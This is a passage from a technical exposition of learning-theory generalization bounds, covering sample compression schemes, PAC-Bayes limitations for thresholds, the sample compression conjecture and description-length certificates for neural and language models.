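In reality the scheme looks at the whole sample before it picks the four. The union bound covers this, because the scheme's choice is always one of a limited number of possible choices. Counting the ways to keep at most $k$ positions and to set $b$ bits gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

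$$R(h) \le \frac{1}{n-k}\Big[\ln\sum_{i=0}^k\binom ni + b\ln 2 + \ln\frac1\delta\Big].$$

The sum is at most $(n+1)^k$, so without side information the bound is of order $(k\ln n + \ln(1/\delta))/n$.

For $k = 4$ and $n = 1{,}000$, there are 41.6 billion ways to choose up to four positions, and the logarithm of that number is 24.5. At 95% confidence, the risk bound is $(24.5 + 3.0)/996 = 2.8\%$. Rectangles in the plane also have VC dimension 4, and the VC bound from the first section has an error term of 0.52 for the same sample, mainly because it also covers predictors that make training mistakes. If no rectangle fits the labels and the rebuilt rectangle mislabels 4% of the unused examples, Hoeffding's inequality replaces $(1-\varepsilon)^{996}$, and the risk bound rises to 15.7%.

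A box in $d$ coordinates has $2d$ faces, so the same scheme may keep as many as $2d$ examples, or 2,000 pictures for 1,000 measurements. However, the trainer may compute the bound from $k$, the number of examples actually kept, which can be much smaller. This requires spreading the failure probability over all possible sizes, which adds only $\ln((k+1)(k+2))$ nats, or 3.4 nats for $k = 4$.

### Stable schemes

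The factor $\ln n$ comes from counting positions, and a coarser count is enough for many schemes. A scheme is *stable* if removing examples that it did not keep never changes the rebuilt predictor. The rectangle scheme is stable because the extreme bass remain extreme when other pictures are removed.

Olivier Bousquet, Steve Hanneke, Shay Moran and Nikita Zhivotovskiy used this property in 2020 to remove the logarithm. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) describes the argument. We divide the 1,000 pictures by position into eight blocks of 125 before looking at them. The four extreme bass lie in at most four blocks. By stability, running the scheme on the 500 pictures in four blocks that contain them gives the same rectangle as running it on all 1,000, so the other 500 pictures serve as a test set. There are 70 ways to choose four blocks out of eight, so the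 union bound covers 70 cases instead of 41.6 billion. The risk bound falls to $(\ln 70 + \ln 20)/500 = 1.4\%$.

With $2k$ blocks there are fewer than $4^k$ choices, and for any stable scheme of size $k$ that makes no training mistakes,

$$R(h) \le \frac{2}{n-2k}\Big[k\ln 4 + \ln\frac1\delta\Big].$$

This formula gives 1.7% for the rectangle. With a million pictures, it gives 0.0017%, while the general bound gives 0.0055%. Sally Floyd and Warmuth had shown that the logarithm is part of the true risk for some unstable schemes, so no better proof could remove it.

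Hanneke and Kontorovich extended the argument to predictors that make training mistakes, where the gap between risk and empirical risk is at most of order $\sqrt{(k + \ln(1/\delta))/n}$. The improvement in this case is mainly theoretical. For $k = 4$ and $n = 1{,}000$, their error term is 0.20, compared with 0.12 from the general argument, and their bound becomes the smaller one only at around 400 million examples.

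### The perceptron and large margins

Linear predictors with a large margin compress to a number of examples that does not depend on the dimension. The simplest proof uses the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958. The algorithm starts with the weight vector $w = 0$ and repeatedly goes through the examples in order. Whenever $w$ fails to give an example $x$ its label $y = \pm1$, the algorithm adds $yx$ to $w$. It stops after a complete pass without mistakes.

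Suppose all inputs have length at most 1 and some vector $w^*$ of length 1 separates the sample with margin $\gamma$. Each mistake increases $\langle w, w^*\rangle$ by at least $\gamma$, because $y\langle x, w^*\rangle \ge \gamma$. Each mistake also increases $\|w\|^2$ by at most 1, because the cross term $2y\langle w,x\rangle$ is never positive when the algorithm errs. After $M$ mistakes,

$$M\gamma \le \langle w, w^*\rangle \le \|w\| \le \sqrt M,$$

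and therefore $M \le 1/\gamma^2$.

The examples on which the perceptron erred form a compression set. Rerunning the algorithm on them alone, in the same order, reproduces every update, because the other examples never changed $w$. Removing any of those other examples therefore has no effect, so the scheme is stable.

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the perceptron keeps at most 100 examples, however many coordinates the inputs have. For $n = 100{,}000$ and 95% confidence, the stable compression bound limits its risk to 0.30%, including the correction for not knowing in advance how many examples it will keep. For the same margin and sample size, the PAC-Bayes bound was 0.84% for a noisy predictor and 1.7% for the original one, and the stability bound was 6.3%. If the perceptron makes only 40 mistakes in training, the stable compression bound falls to 0.13%.

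The support vector machine, which returns the separating predictor with the largest margin, is also a stable scheme. In $d$ coordinates, some $d+1$ examples are enough to determine its output. Its risk is therefore at most of order $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/n$ when the data are separable, which settled a question that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had left open in 1974. Hanneke and Kontorovich proved a margin version of order

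$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2n} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

for both the support vector machine and the perceptron. They note that no learning algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below order $\min\{d, 1/\gamma^2\}/n$, so the bound is the best possible up to a constant. The PAC-Bayes margin bound of Biggs and Guedj has an additional factor of $\ln n$, but it covers every linear predictor with the given margin, whereas this result is about two particular algorithms.

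As before, the bound grows with the dimension if the margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, because the perceptron may then keep $d$ examples. A bound can also depend on the dimension through the geometry of the data. Hanneke and Kontorovich analyse a version of the nearest-neighbour rule that keeps a *$\gamma$-net*, a subset of the examples in which no two are closer than $\gamma$ and every other example is within $\gamma$ of a kept one. Their bound depends only on the size of the net, but this grows exponentially with $d$ if the inputs fill a cube in $d$ dimensions. The rule is therefore useful only when the data lie close together or near a low-dimensional surface.

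### Training a neural network on few examples

Ordinary neural network training does not produce a small compression set, since every example affects the weights. In 2024, Dario Paccagnan and colleagues proposed Pick-To-Learn, a method designed to produce one. It tests the initial network on all the training data, picks the example with the largest loss, and trains on that example alone. It then tests the new network on the remaining examples, picks the one with the largest loss, and trains again on all the picked examples. It repeats this until the network makes no mistakes on the remaining examples. If training uses a fixed random seed, anyone with the picked examples can reproduce the final network.

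An example that the method never picks has no effect on the run, so the scheme is stable. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the stable bound is 3.1% if the method picks 100 of them and 15.7% if it picks 500. At 2,000 it is 93%, which is almost vacuous. The number of weights does not appear. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2025), in *Sample Compression Unleashed*, point out that two networks of different sizes get the same guarantee if they reach the same empirical loss with the same number of kept examples. They extended the theory from the 0–1 loss to real-valued losses, and they trained networks as large as DistilBERT, a compact language model, in this way. (Compressing the weights into a short description is a separate technique, which the next section covers.)

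The main disadvantage is that the method changes how the network is trained. Picking 500 examples one at a time means training 500 times, and the final network learns directly from only 5% of the data. The bound is small when a few hard examples determine the labels of the rest. If a task has many unrelated exceptions or noisy labels, the method has to pick most of those examples.

### Thresholds, which PAC-Bayes cannot explain

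A learner can compress a threshold on a line to a single example by keeping the largest number labelled 0 and labelling everything above it 1. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the general compression bound on the error rate is 0.99%. A rule that places the threshold halfway between the two classes must keep two examples, which raises the bound to 1.6%. Neither bound depends on the number of possible thresholds.

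The PAC-Bayes bound can depend on the number of possible inputs. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to $N$, all equally likely, and the true threshold is at the midpoint. The learner returns the largest number labelled 0 in a sample of $n$ as its threshold. This number typically lies about $N/n$ below the midpoint, but its exact position is random. Even the best prior for this distribution has an average divergence of about $1 + \ln(N/n)$ nats from a posterior concentrated on the returned threshold. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $N = 10^{1000}$, that is 2,297 nats, so the square-root bound is vacuous and the small-kl bound is 90%.

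In this example, the trainer can reduce the divergence from a uniform prior to about 6.5 nats for any large $N$ by spreading the posterior evenly over all the thresholds that fit the sample. The same approach fails on other distributions. Suppose the possible inputs are $10, 100, 1000, \dots, 10^N$. If the smallest number labelled 1 in the sample is $10^b$, then at least 90% of the thresholds that fit the sample lie between $10^{b-1}$ and $10^b$, and these label all the possible inputs identically. The posterior is again concentrated on one of many possible labellings, and the divergence grows with $\ln N$.

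Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that no remedy works for all distributions. For any algorithm that turns samples of size $n$ into posteriors, and any number $K$, there is a distribution whose labels some threshold predicts perfectly, but on which every prior chosen independently of the sample runs into the same problem. With probability at least 1/16 over the sample, either the posterior's divergence from the prior exceeds $K$ or the posterior's risk exceeds 25%. This is true even if the prior depends on the distribution. Yet any method that returns a threshold consistent with the data needs fewer than 50 examples to achieve a risk below 25% with 99% confidence.

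Livni and Moran choose the hard distribution after the algorithm, because no single distribution is hard for all algorithms. If the distribution of inputs is known, a list of about $1/\varepsilon$ thresholds contains a good approximation to every other threshold, and a uniform prior on the list gives a small bound. They first use Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics about the regular patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. It provides a large set of numbers, such as the powers of ten in the example above, on which the algorithm responds to the order of the examples and their labels but hardly at all to the numbers themselves. The hard distribution is uniform on this set, with the true threshold in the middle.

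On the chosen set, the probability that a predictor drawn from the posterior assigns $x$ the label 1 depends almost only on how many training examples lie below $x$. If the algorithm has learned, this probability is low at one end of the set and high at the other, so it must jump by at least order $1/n$ at one of the examples. If that example moves to any of the $M$ positions that leave the order unchanged, while the others stay fixed, the jump moves with it. Enough draws from the posterior would therefore reveal the example's position, so no single prior can be close to all $M$ of the resulting posteriors. Livni and Moran show that, for at least a quarter of the positions, the divergence between the posterior and the prior is at least of order $\ln M/(n^2\ln\ln M)$. For a fixed $n$, this grows without limit as the set gets larger.

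*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) uses the result for thresholds to show that a class has a learner whose posterior stays close to some prior in this sense only if its *Littlestone dimension* is finite. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on every learner that predicts labels one at a time, when some member of the class must get all the labels right. Half-spaces have infinite Littlestone dimension in any number of coordinates, because they include the thresholds along each axis.

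The NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) records an objection that Livni and Moran had analysed a loose version of the PAC-Bayes bound, along with the reply that Seeger's tighter bound can fail too. A more serious limitation is that the number of possible inputs, $N$, has to be enormous, because the Ramsey step shrinks the set of inputs by taking the logarithm of its size about $n$ times. Livni and Moran acknowledge that a PAC-Bayes bound might still work if the sample size grew with $\log^* N$, the number of times you take the logarithm of $N$ to get down to 1. With base-2 logarithms, this number is only 5 for $N = 2^{65{,}536}$. On a computer that stores inputs as 64-bit numbers, a uniform prior over all thresholds gives a KL divergence of at most 44.4 nats. With 1,000 examples and no training mistakes, the small-kl bound is then about 5%, which is five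 times the compression bound but far from vacuous.

### Letting the prior see the data

Livni and Moran's theorem also does not rule out priors that depend on the sample, such as Seeger's, which the trainer builds on part of the data. Suppose we choose a threshold using 500 of the 1,000 examples and make it both prior and posterior. On average it makes about one mistake on the other 500, and with one mistake the small-kl bound is 2.0% for any $N$. The theorem does not exclude this because the prior depends on half of the sample, which comes from the hard distribution itself.

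Conditional mutual information (CMI) gives a similar result without setting any data aside. It measures how much information the output carries about the coin tosses that picked the $n$ training examples out of $2n$. The threshold rule returns one of the $2n$ numbers or the default, so its output has at most $2n+1$ possible values and its CMI is at most $\ln(2n+1)$ nats. For $n = 1{,}000$ this is 7.6 nats, and the bound on the expected gap is 0.12, again for any $N$. The same counting argument applies to every compression scheme of size $k$ with $b$ side-information bits, whose CMI is at most $k\ln(2n+1) + b\ln 2$. These bounds on the gap hold only on average over samples, and they keep the logarithm that the bounds for stable schemes avoid.

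A compression bound is close to a PAC-Bayes bound with an unusual prior. Bazinet and colleagues fix a probability distribution $P$ over which positions in the sample to keep, and the logarithm of $1/P$ for the chosen positions replaces the divergence. This distribution does not depend on the data, but the predictors it gives weight to do. In the threshold example, the prior covers 1,000 positions in a list instead of $10^{1000}$ possible thresholds. Livni and Moran's result therefore applies to priors that assign weight to predictors before the sample arrives, and does not rule out all information-based bounds for thresholds.

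### Does every learnable class compress?

Littlestone and Warmuth proved that a class with a compression scheme of bounded size is PAC learnable, and asked whether the converse holds. For two labels, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension $d$ is finite, so the question was whether every such class has a scheme whose size depends only on $d$. In 1995 Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that size $O(d)$ is always enough, which is known as the *sample compression conjecture*.

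Many structured classes have small schemes. Half-spaces have stable schemes of order $d$, and Floyd and Warmuth found schemes of size exactly $d$ for *maximum* classes, which produce as many labellings as their VC dimension allows. They suggested enlarging an arbitrary class to a maximum one and using its scheme. Zachary Chase and colleagues proved in 2024 that for some classes the enlarged class must have a VC dimension exponential in $d$, so this approach cannot prove the conjecture.

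The first general schemes came from *boosting*, which combines many mediocre predictors into a good one. However we weight the examples in a sample, some set of order $d$ of them is enough to train a predictor that is right on at least two thirds of the total weight. A boosting algorithm trains such a predictor, raises the weight of the examples it gets wrong, and repeats. The training error of the majority vote falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so after order $\ln n$ rounds it is below $1/n$ and therefore zero. The scheme keeps the examples used to train all these predictors, of order $d\ln n$ in total, plus some side information, so its size grows with the sample.

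Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, removed the dependence on $n$. They replaced the rounds of boosting with von Neumann's minimax theorem. Every weighting of the sample has a predictor that is right on two thirds of the weight, so the theorem gives a single probability distribution over predictors under which each example gets the right label with probability at least two thirds. The remaining problem is to replace this distribution with a short list of predictors. If we draw $T$ predictors from the distribution, a union bound over the $n$ examples shows that a majority vote works when $T$ is of order $\ln n$, which is no improvement. Moran and Yehudayoff instead treated each example as a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every predictor. These functions form the *dual class*, with VC dimension $d^*$. By uniform convergence for the dual class, $T$ of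 order $d^*$ is enough to keep the share of correct votes on every example within 1/8 of its expected value. That share is therefore at least $2/3 - 1/8$, which is more than half.

The scheme keeps on the order of $dd^*$ examples. For half-spaces in $r$ dimensions, points and half-spaces play symmetric roles, so $d^*$ is also at most $r$ and the total size is of order $r^2\ln r$. But the only general limit is $d^* < 2^{d+1}$, which some classes nearly reach, so the size for an arbitrary class is $2^{O(d)}$. With $d = 20$, the limit on $d^*$ is about two million.

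In October 2026 Goldberg and colleagues still described the gap between $O(d)$ and $2^{O(d)}$ as open. The following month Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, proved that $O(d^2\log^2 d)$ examples and $O(d\log^2 d)$ bits of side information are always enough. Cogentic, an AI system that coordinates several agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, found the proof autonomously. It was told to resolve the conjecture but was not given an approach. Its first scheme was of order $d^{16}$, up to logarithmic factors, and it improved this to $d^6$, then $d^3$, then the published bound, at a total cost of about $344. The human authors, who include Moran and Warmuth, then simplified the proof and related it to earlier work.

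### How the new scheme works

Like the 2015 scheme, the new one rebuilds a weighted majority vote. It avoids the dual class by using a set of examples, without their labels, to specify which predictors vote.

We fix an order on the predictors in the class before any data arrive. (By a standard argument, we can assume that the class is finite.) Any set $W$ of examples divides the class into *cells*, each consisting of predictors that agree on every example in $W$. The first predictor in each cell is its *representative*. Anyone who knows $W$ and the order can list all the representatives. A class of VC dimension $d$ can label $|W|$ points in at most $(|W|+1)^d$ ways, so there are at most that many representatives.

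Suppose the representatives can be weighted so that, on each example in the sample, those that are wrong hold at most a quarter of the weight. Then the *multiplicative weights* algorithm can find a suitable vote using only a few labelled examples. It starts with equal weights. In each round, the compressor finds the example on which the representatives that are wrong hold the most weight, records it with its label, and reduces the weight of each of those representatives. A standard theorem limits how much worse the algorithm does over all the rounds than the best fixed weights. It follows that after $8d\log_2(|W|+1)$ rounds, rounding the logarithm up, if we average the weights over the rounds, the representatives that are wrong on any example in the sample hold less than half of the weight. The weighted majority vote is therefore right on the whole sample. Repeating the same updates on the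 recorded examples rebuilds the vote. This takes on the order of $d\log d$ labelled examples, and the side information gives their order and marks which of them belong to $W$.

The difficult part is finding a small $W$ whose representatives are good enough. Cai and colleagues begin with $W$ empty, so there is only one cell, and put all the weight on one predictor $c^*$ that labels the sample correctly. This predictor is probably not the cell's representative. In each round, the compressor shifts weight within cells towards predictors that come earlier in the order. It lets the total weight on predictors that mislabel any given example rise by at most a small amount $\alpha$ per round.

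A cell with only two predictors shows how this leads to new members of $W$. Suppose $c^*$ is second in the order, and the first predictor, $g$, is wrong on a single example $x_0$. The compressor moves weight from $c^*$ to $g$ until the error on $x_0$ reaches its limit. The example that stops the transfer also distinguishes the two predictors, so adding $x_0$ to $W$ puts them in separate cells and makes $c^*$ a representative. In larger cells, many examples can block the transfer at once. Linear programming duality turns them into a probability distribution over the sample. An example drawn from this distribution tends to separate predictors that have a lot of weight between them in their cell's order.

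If cells that are each dominated by a single predictor hold at least half of the total weight, one final batch of examples separates each dominant predictor from everything before it. The dominant predictors become representatives and together carry more than a quarter of the total weight, and the search ends. Otherwise, most of the weight is in cells with no dominant predictor. About $2/\alpha$ random examples then split these cells enough to raise the entropy of the cell weights, $\sum_j w_j\log_2(1/w_j)$, by more than 1/128 of a bit.

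The entropy starts at zero and rises by at least a fixed amount each time the search continues, but it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of cells. That logarithm is at most $d\log_2(|W|+1)$, which grows only slowly with $W$, so the search must end within some number of rounds $R$ of order $d\log d$. Setting $\alpha = 1/(16R)$ keeps the total error on every example below 1/16. Since the representatives hold at least a quarter of the weight, at most a quarter of their weight is wrong on any example, as the voting step requires. Each of the $R$ rounds adds about $32R$ examples, so $W$ has on the order of $R^2$ examples, or $d^2\log^2 d$. The final batch is of the same order.

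The constants in the proof are very large. For $d = 10$, its limit on the size of $W$ is more than 850 billion examples, so the bound allows $W$ to contain the whole of any smaller sample. The theorem also doesn't improve the known risk bounds for general classes. Ignoring logarithms, a scheme of size $d^2$ needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon$ examples to guarantee a risk of $\varepsilon$, while other methods need only $d/\varepsilon$. The theorem matters because it shows that a polynomial number of examples is always enough to recover the labels of an arbitrarily large sample. Cai and colleagues note that the unlabelled examples in $W$ account for most of the scheme's size. It remains open whether a scheme of size $O(d)$ is always possible.

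Learnable classes with any finite number of labels greater than two also have compression schemes of bounded size. With infinitely many labels, some learnable classes have only schemes whose size grows with the sample. The same can happen with two labels when predictors leave some inputs unlabelled. If their size grows slowly with the sample size $n$, these schemes can still give useful bounds, including for learning that is robust to perturbed inputs.

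### Why the size cannot be free of $d$

No compression scheme can remove the dependence on $d$ for all classes. If a class shatters $d$ points, they can be labelled in $2^d$ ways, and the scheme must produce a different message for each labelling because the rebuilt predictor has to recover the labels. With 20 points there are 1,048,576 labellings. Keeping at most five labelled points allows only 583,569 messages, so a scheme without side information must sometimes keep at least six. Floyd and Warmuth used this kind of count to show that every class of VC dimension $d$ requires a scheme to keep at least $d/5$ examples. Side information can replace some of the examples, but the total number of examples and bits must still be at least of order $d$.

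For some classes, a fixed number of bits of side information does not reduce the number of examples a scheme must keep. One such class, of VC dimension $d$, consists of the predictors that label at most $d$ whole numbers 1 and all others 0. There are about $N^d/d!$ ways to choose which $d$ of the numbers up to $N$ to label 1. With $k$ kept examples and a fixed number of bits, the number of possible messages grows only as $N^k$, so any scheme with $k < d$ fails once $N$ is large enough. No two-label class is known to need more labelled examples than its VC dimension, but Dömötör Pálvölgyi and Gábor Tardos found a class of VC dimension 2 that needs three examples if the scheme has to discard their labels.

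The perceptron avoids these lower bounds because it only has to compress samples with a margin. Half-spaces through the origin can label at most $1/\gamma^2$ points of length 1 or less in every possible way with margin $\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.1$, the counting argument therefore applies to at most 100 points, even in a million dimensions. Without the margin condition, half-spaces in a million dimensions can shatter a million points, and some samples cannot be compressed to fewer than 200,000 examples.

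## Bounds from short descriptions of large models

A sample compression scheme rebuilds a predictor from a few training examples, while a description-length bound uses a file that specifies the trained predictor without reference to any example. Identifying one of 500,000 photographs for a compression scheme takes only 19 bits, even if the photograph itself contains millions, because the rebuilding rule already has access to the sample. A file of network weights cannot refer to the sample, so the bound counts all of the file's bits. However, any number of examples may influence the weights, provided that the resulting model has a short description.

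*Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations* (Leblanc, Bazinet et al., 2025) combines the two. It trains one network to reduce a dataset to a few examples and a short message, and to produce a second network's weights from these alone. The bound includes a penalty for the positions of the examples in the dataset and for the message.

### From a code to a bound

Suppose we fix a code before seeing the data that gives each predictor $h$ a string of $L(h)$ bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. The values $2^{-L(h)}$ then add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so we can use them as prior probabilities $P(h)$. The KL term for returning a single predictor is $\ln(1/P(h)) = L(h)\ln 2$, and the PAC-Bayes theorem gives a gap of at most $\sqrt{(L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta))/(2n)}$.

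For a single predictor we can drop the $2\sqrt n$. Apply the one-sided Hoeffding inequality to each $h$ with its own failure probability, $\delta\,2^{-L(h)}$. These add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is often called the *Occam bound*. With 500,000 examples, a gap of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the numerator may be at most $2n \times 0.1^2 = 10{,}000$ nats. Subtracting 3 nats for $\ln(1/\delta)$ and dividing by $\ln 2$ leaves 14,423 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes, for the model's description. Halving the gap to 0.05 reduces this limit to 450 bytes.

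A model with 4 billion weights takes up 2 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, about a million times the budget. But the trainer need only describe the change from a base model chosen without using the sample. The base model is then part of the decoder and adds nothing to the description length, whatever its size.

### From handwritten digits to language models

Modern interest in numerical bounds for neural networks owes much to a 2017 paper by Dziugaite and Roy, which used Gaussian noise on the weights instead of a code. They trained a network with about 470,000 weights on 55,000 images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They bounded the noisy network's error rate by 16%, while its test error was about 3%.

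In 2019 Wenda Zhou and colleagues used codes to bound the error rate of MobileNet, an image classifier. They removed and rounded its weights until its effective size was about 350 kilobytes, which gave a bound of 96.5% on ImageNet, where guessing among the 1,000 classes gives an error rate of 99.9%. In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds for language models by restricting training to a small set of directions in weight space. For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, they bounded the loss by 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for uniform guessing.

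These codes describe the final weights, so a larger model usually needs a longer file even if it has learned no more. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes how to repeat the training. An older method of this kind records the training data, compressed using the model's predictions. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a model that initially gives heads a 50% probability uses 1 bit to record the first toss. After it has learned the right probability, each further toss still adds 0.47 bits on average, though there is nothing left to learn.

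The student model generates candidate coin tosses from a random seed shared with the decoder. A teacher trained on real data accepts one candidate, using a rule that makes the accepted tosses land heads 90% of the time. The file records only which candidate the teacher accepted. Apart from a small overhead, the number of bits this takes is the KL divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's, which is 0.53 bits per toss at first and zero once the two agree. The decoder can regenerate the accepted candidates and repeat the student's training without the teacher.

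For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the file comes to roughly 1 bit per weight. The bound for such models allows a gap per token of

$$C\ln V + (\Sigma + \sqrt2)\sqrt C,$$

where $C$ is the description length in nats per training token, $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $\Sigma$ reflects how much the loss varies. At 1 bit per weight, $C = \ln 2/20 \approx 0.035$. With a vocabulary of 50,257 and leaving out the $\Sigma$ term, the gap is 0.64 nats. At 4 bits per weight it is 2.0 nats. Qiu and colleagues compared their bounds with those for an imaginary 4-bit model that loses no accuracy in rounding, and theirs were tighter for models with up to billions of weights. The number of bits per weight also fell as the models grew, so the bound became tighter with scale.

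### A one-kilobyte update to a four-billion-weight model

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) proves such bounds for a later stage of training, in which a model answers prompts, a program checks each answer, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The base model is Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion weights.

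Their method first trains a teacher with few restrictions on size. The teacher is the base model plus a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. Even the smallest standard adapter is too large to certify. In *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a blog post about the work, Zhu, Alur and Kang say it is more than 500 times their budget of a few kilobytes.

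The student therefore uses a much smaller update called TinyLoRA. For each weight matrix $W_0$, take its 16 strongest singular directions, $W_0 \approx U\Sigma V^T$, and change the matrix by

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{16} v_iP_i\Big)V^T.$$

The decoder can compute $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ from the base model and generate the random matrices $P_i$ from a fixed seed. Only the 16 numbers $v_i$ for each weight matrix come from training, for a total of 3,984 numbers across 249 matrices.

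Training such a small update by reward alone works less well because each answer receives only one score. Instead, the student writes answers and the teacher's probabilities provide a training signal at every token. This raised the certified accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average compared with training the same small update directly. Finally, Zhu and colleagues round each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values. The file contains the rounded numbers, 80 bits for the five values and 4 bits to record how many values were used, which was chosen from ten options.

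Sampling adds another source of randomness, since the same model can answer a prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. Adding suitable random noise to each token's score and taking the token with the highest total gives the same distribution as ordinary sampling. The noise does not depend on the model, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as it does to the prompts. With $n$ training prompts, 64 answers per prompt and a file of $C$ bits, the certified accuracy is the student's measured accuracy minus

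$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{64}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2 + 2\ln C + \ln(3/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2\times4096}}.$$

The term $2\ln C$ accounts for encoding the length of the file. The last square root is needed because Zhu and colleagues estimated training accuracy on a random subset of 4,096 prompts. The table gives the file sizes and the gap from this formula at 95% confidence.

| Task | Training prompts | File size | Gap (percentage points) |
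|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits (966 bytes) | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits (428 bytes) | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits (464 bytes) | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits (998 bytes) | 6.0 |

The certified accuracies exceed the base model's measured accuracy by 9 to 51 points. The students keep 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their updates are on average 14,796 times more compressible.

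For database queries, Zhu and colleagues also certify the average training reward. The reward is 1 for a correct query, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed one. They report a certified reward of 0.56, compared with measured rewards of 0.64 for the student and 0.04 for the base model. But the reward has a range of 2, which doubles every term of the formula. The gap between the student's measured and certified rewards should then be about 0.12, and the certified reward about 0.52.

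All these certificates assume that the base model is independent of the training prompts. The prompts come from public datasets that existed before the Qwen team released the model in February 2026. If the model's earlier training included some of these prompts, the prior depends on the sample and the theorem no longer applies.

### Certifying a model without changing it

Both of these 2026 methods certify a student, while the model that people want to deploy may be the teacher or some other network trained in the ordinary way. One answer is to deploy the student and accept the loss of accuracy. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, offer another, which leaves the original network $f$ unchanged and uses a certified *surrogate* $h$ to bound its error. Whenever $f$ is wrong, either $h$ is wrong as well or the two give different answers, so

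$$R(f) \le R(h) + P\big(f(x) \ne h(x)\big).$$

A compression or PAC-Bayes bound limits the first term. The second needs no labels, so we can estimate it by running both models on fresh unlabelled inputs. If they disagree on $k$ of $m$ inputs, the exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit on how often they disagree in general, and neither limit depends on the complexity of $f$.

Bazinet and colleagues tested this on a classifier for handwritten digits (MNIST), which had a test error of 0.50%, and one for small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), which had a test error of 5.84%. The table gives the certified upper limits on their error rates at 99% confidence.

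| How the surrogate was certified | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Short description | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Sample compression (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.9% | 57.1% |

Two earlier kinds of bound that apply directly to the unmodified networks were much looser. One, based on dividing up the input space, gave 87% and 91%. The other, based on the size of the weights, gave values far above 100%.

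The bound adds the surrogate's error to its rate of disagreement with the original network, and a weak surrogate increases both. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate with a short description had a test error of 15.0%, compared with 5.8% for the original network, so the two must disagree on at least 9.2% of inputs. The bound therefore cannot fall much below 24%, even with unlimited data.

The description, about 30 bytes, also contributes little here. Bazinet and colleagues first trained this surrogate on half of the training set, then described only what it learned from the remaining data. They report that the description-length bound favoured updates so small that the surrogate improved little or not at all after the first stage.

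They also certified two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Here they trained the surrogates to imitate the original models on the unlabelled reviews, so the estimate of disagreement also had to include a penalty for the length of the surrogate's description. The loss they used cannot exceed 0.18. DistilBERT had a certified loss of 0.059 and a test loss of 0.012. GPT-2 had a certified loss of 0.152, which is close to vacuous, and a test loss of 0.010.

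The disagreement term is useful even without a certified surrogate. For versions of the same two models rounded to 4 bits, the best disagreement bounds were about 2%. Replacing the original with such a version therefore raises the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points, though neither the original nor the rounded version has its own certificate.

### Why not use a test set?

The best bound in the table uses a test set to evaluate the surrogate, but using one to evaluate the original network directly would give a tighter bound. CIFAR-10 includes labels for the roughly 9,000 images that were used without them to measure disagreement. If the network misclassifies 5.84% of these images, the small-kl test-set bound is 6.6% at 99% confidence, compared with 17.4% through the best surrogate. Disagreement bounds are therefore most useful when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are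 expensive.

The reinforcement-learning bounds do poorly in the same comparison. Zhu and colleagues trained each teacher and each student for 200 steps of 64 prompts, so the pair saw at most 25,600 prompts, less than 6% of any of the datasets. All the prompts in a dataset count as training data in the formula, but most of them could have served as a test set. With 4,096 unused prompts and 64 answers to each, Hoeffding's inequality gives a gap of 1.9 points at 95% confidence, or 2.5 points if we allow for choosing among ten rounding schemes. The description-length bound for mathematics has a gap of 10.9 points. A test set would also certify the teacher directly, without distillation or rounding.

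Holding out data leaves less for training, which matters when examples are scarce but not with 400,000 prompts. A better argument for description length is that a test score stops being a fair estimate if developers keep adjusting the model after seeing how it does on the same examples. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies this problem in AI agents that do machine-learning research and repeatedly check their work against one validation set. It uses a result that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2015. If a message from a list fixed in advance is enough to rebuild the final model without the validation data, the Occam bound applies with the length of that message, however many times the agent looked at its score.

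Suppose someone who has the training data can reproduce the agent's final model from a description of 20 tokens, using a vocabulary of 50,000. The description is 312 bits long, so with 50,000 validation examples the gap is at most 4.7 points at 95% confidence. With a test set of the same size, the bound would be 0.5 points, but the set could be used only once, after the model is final.

### The theorem for a changed distribution

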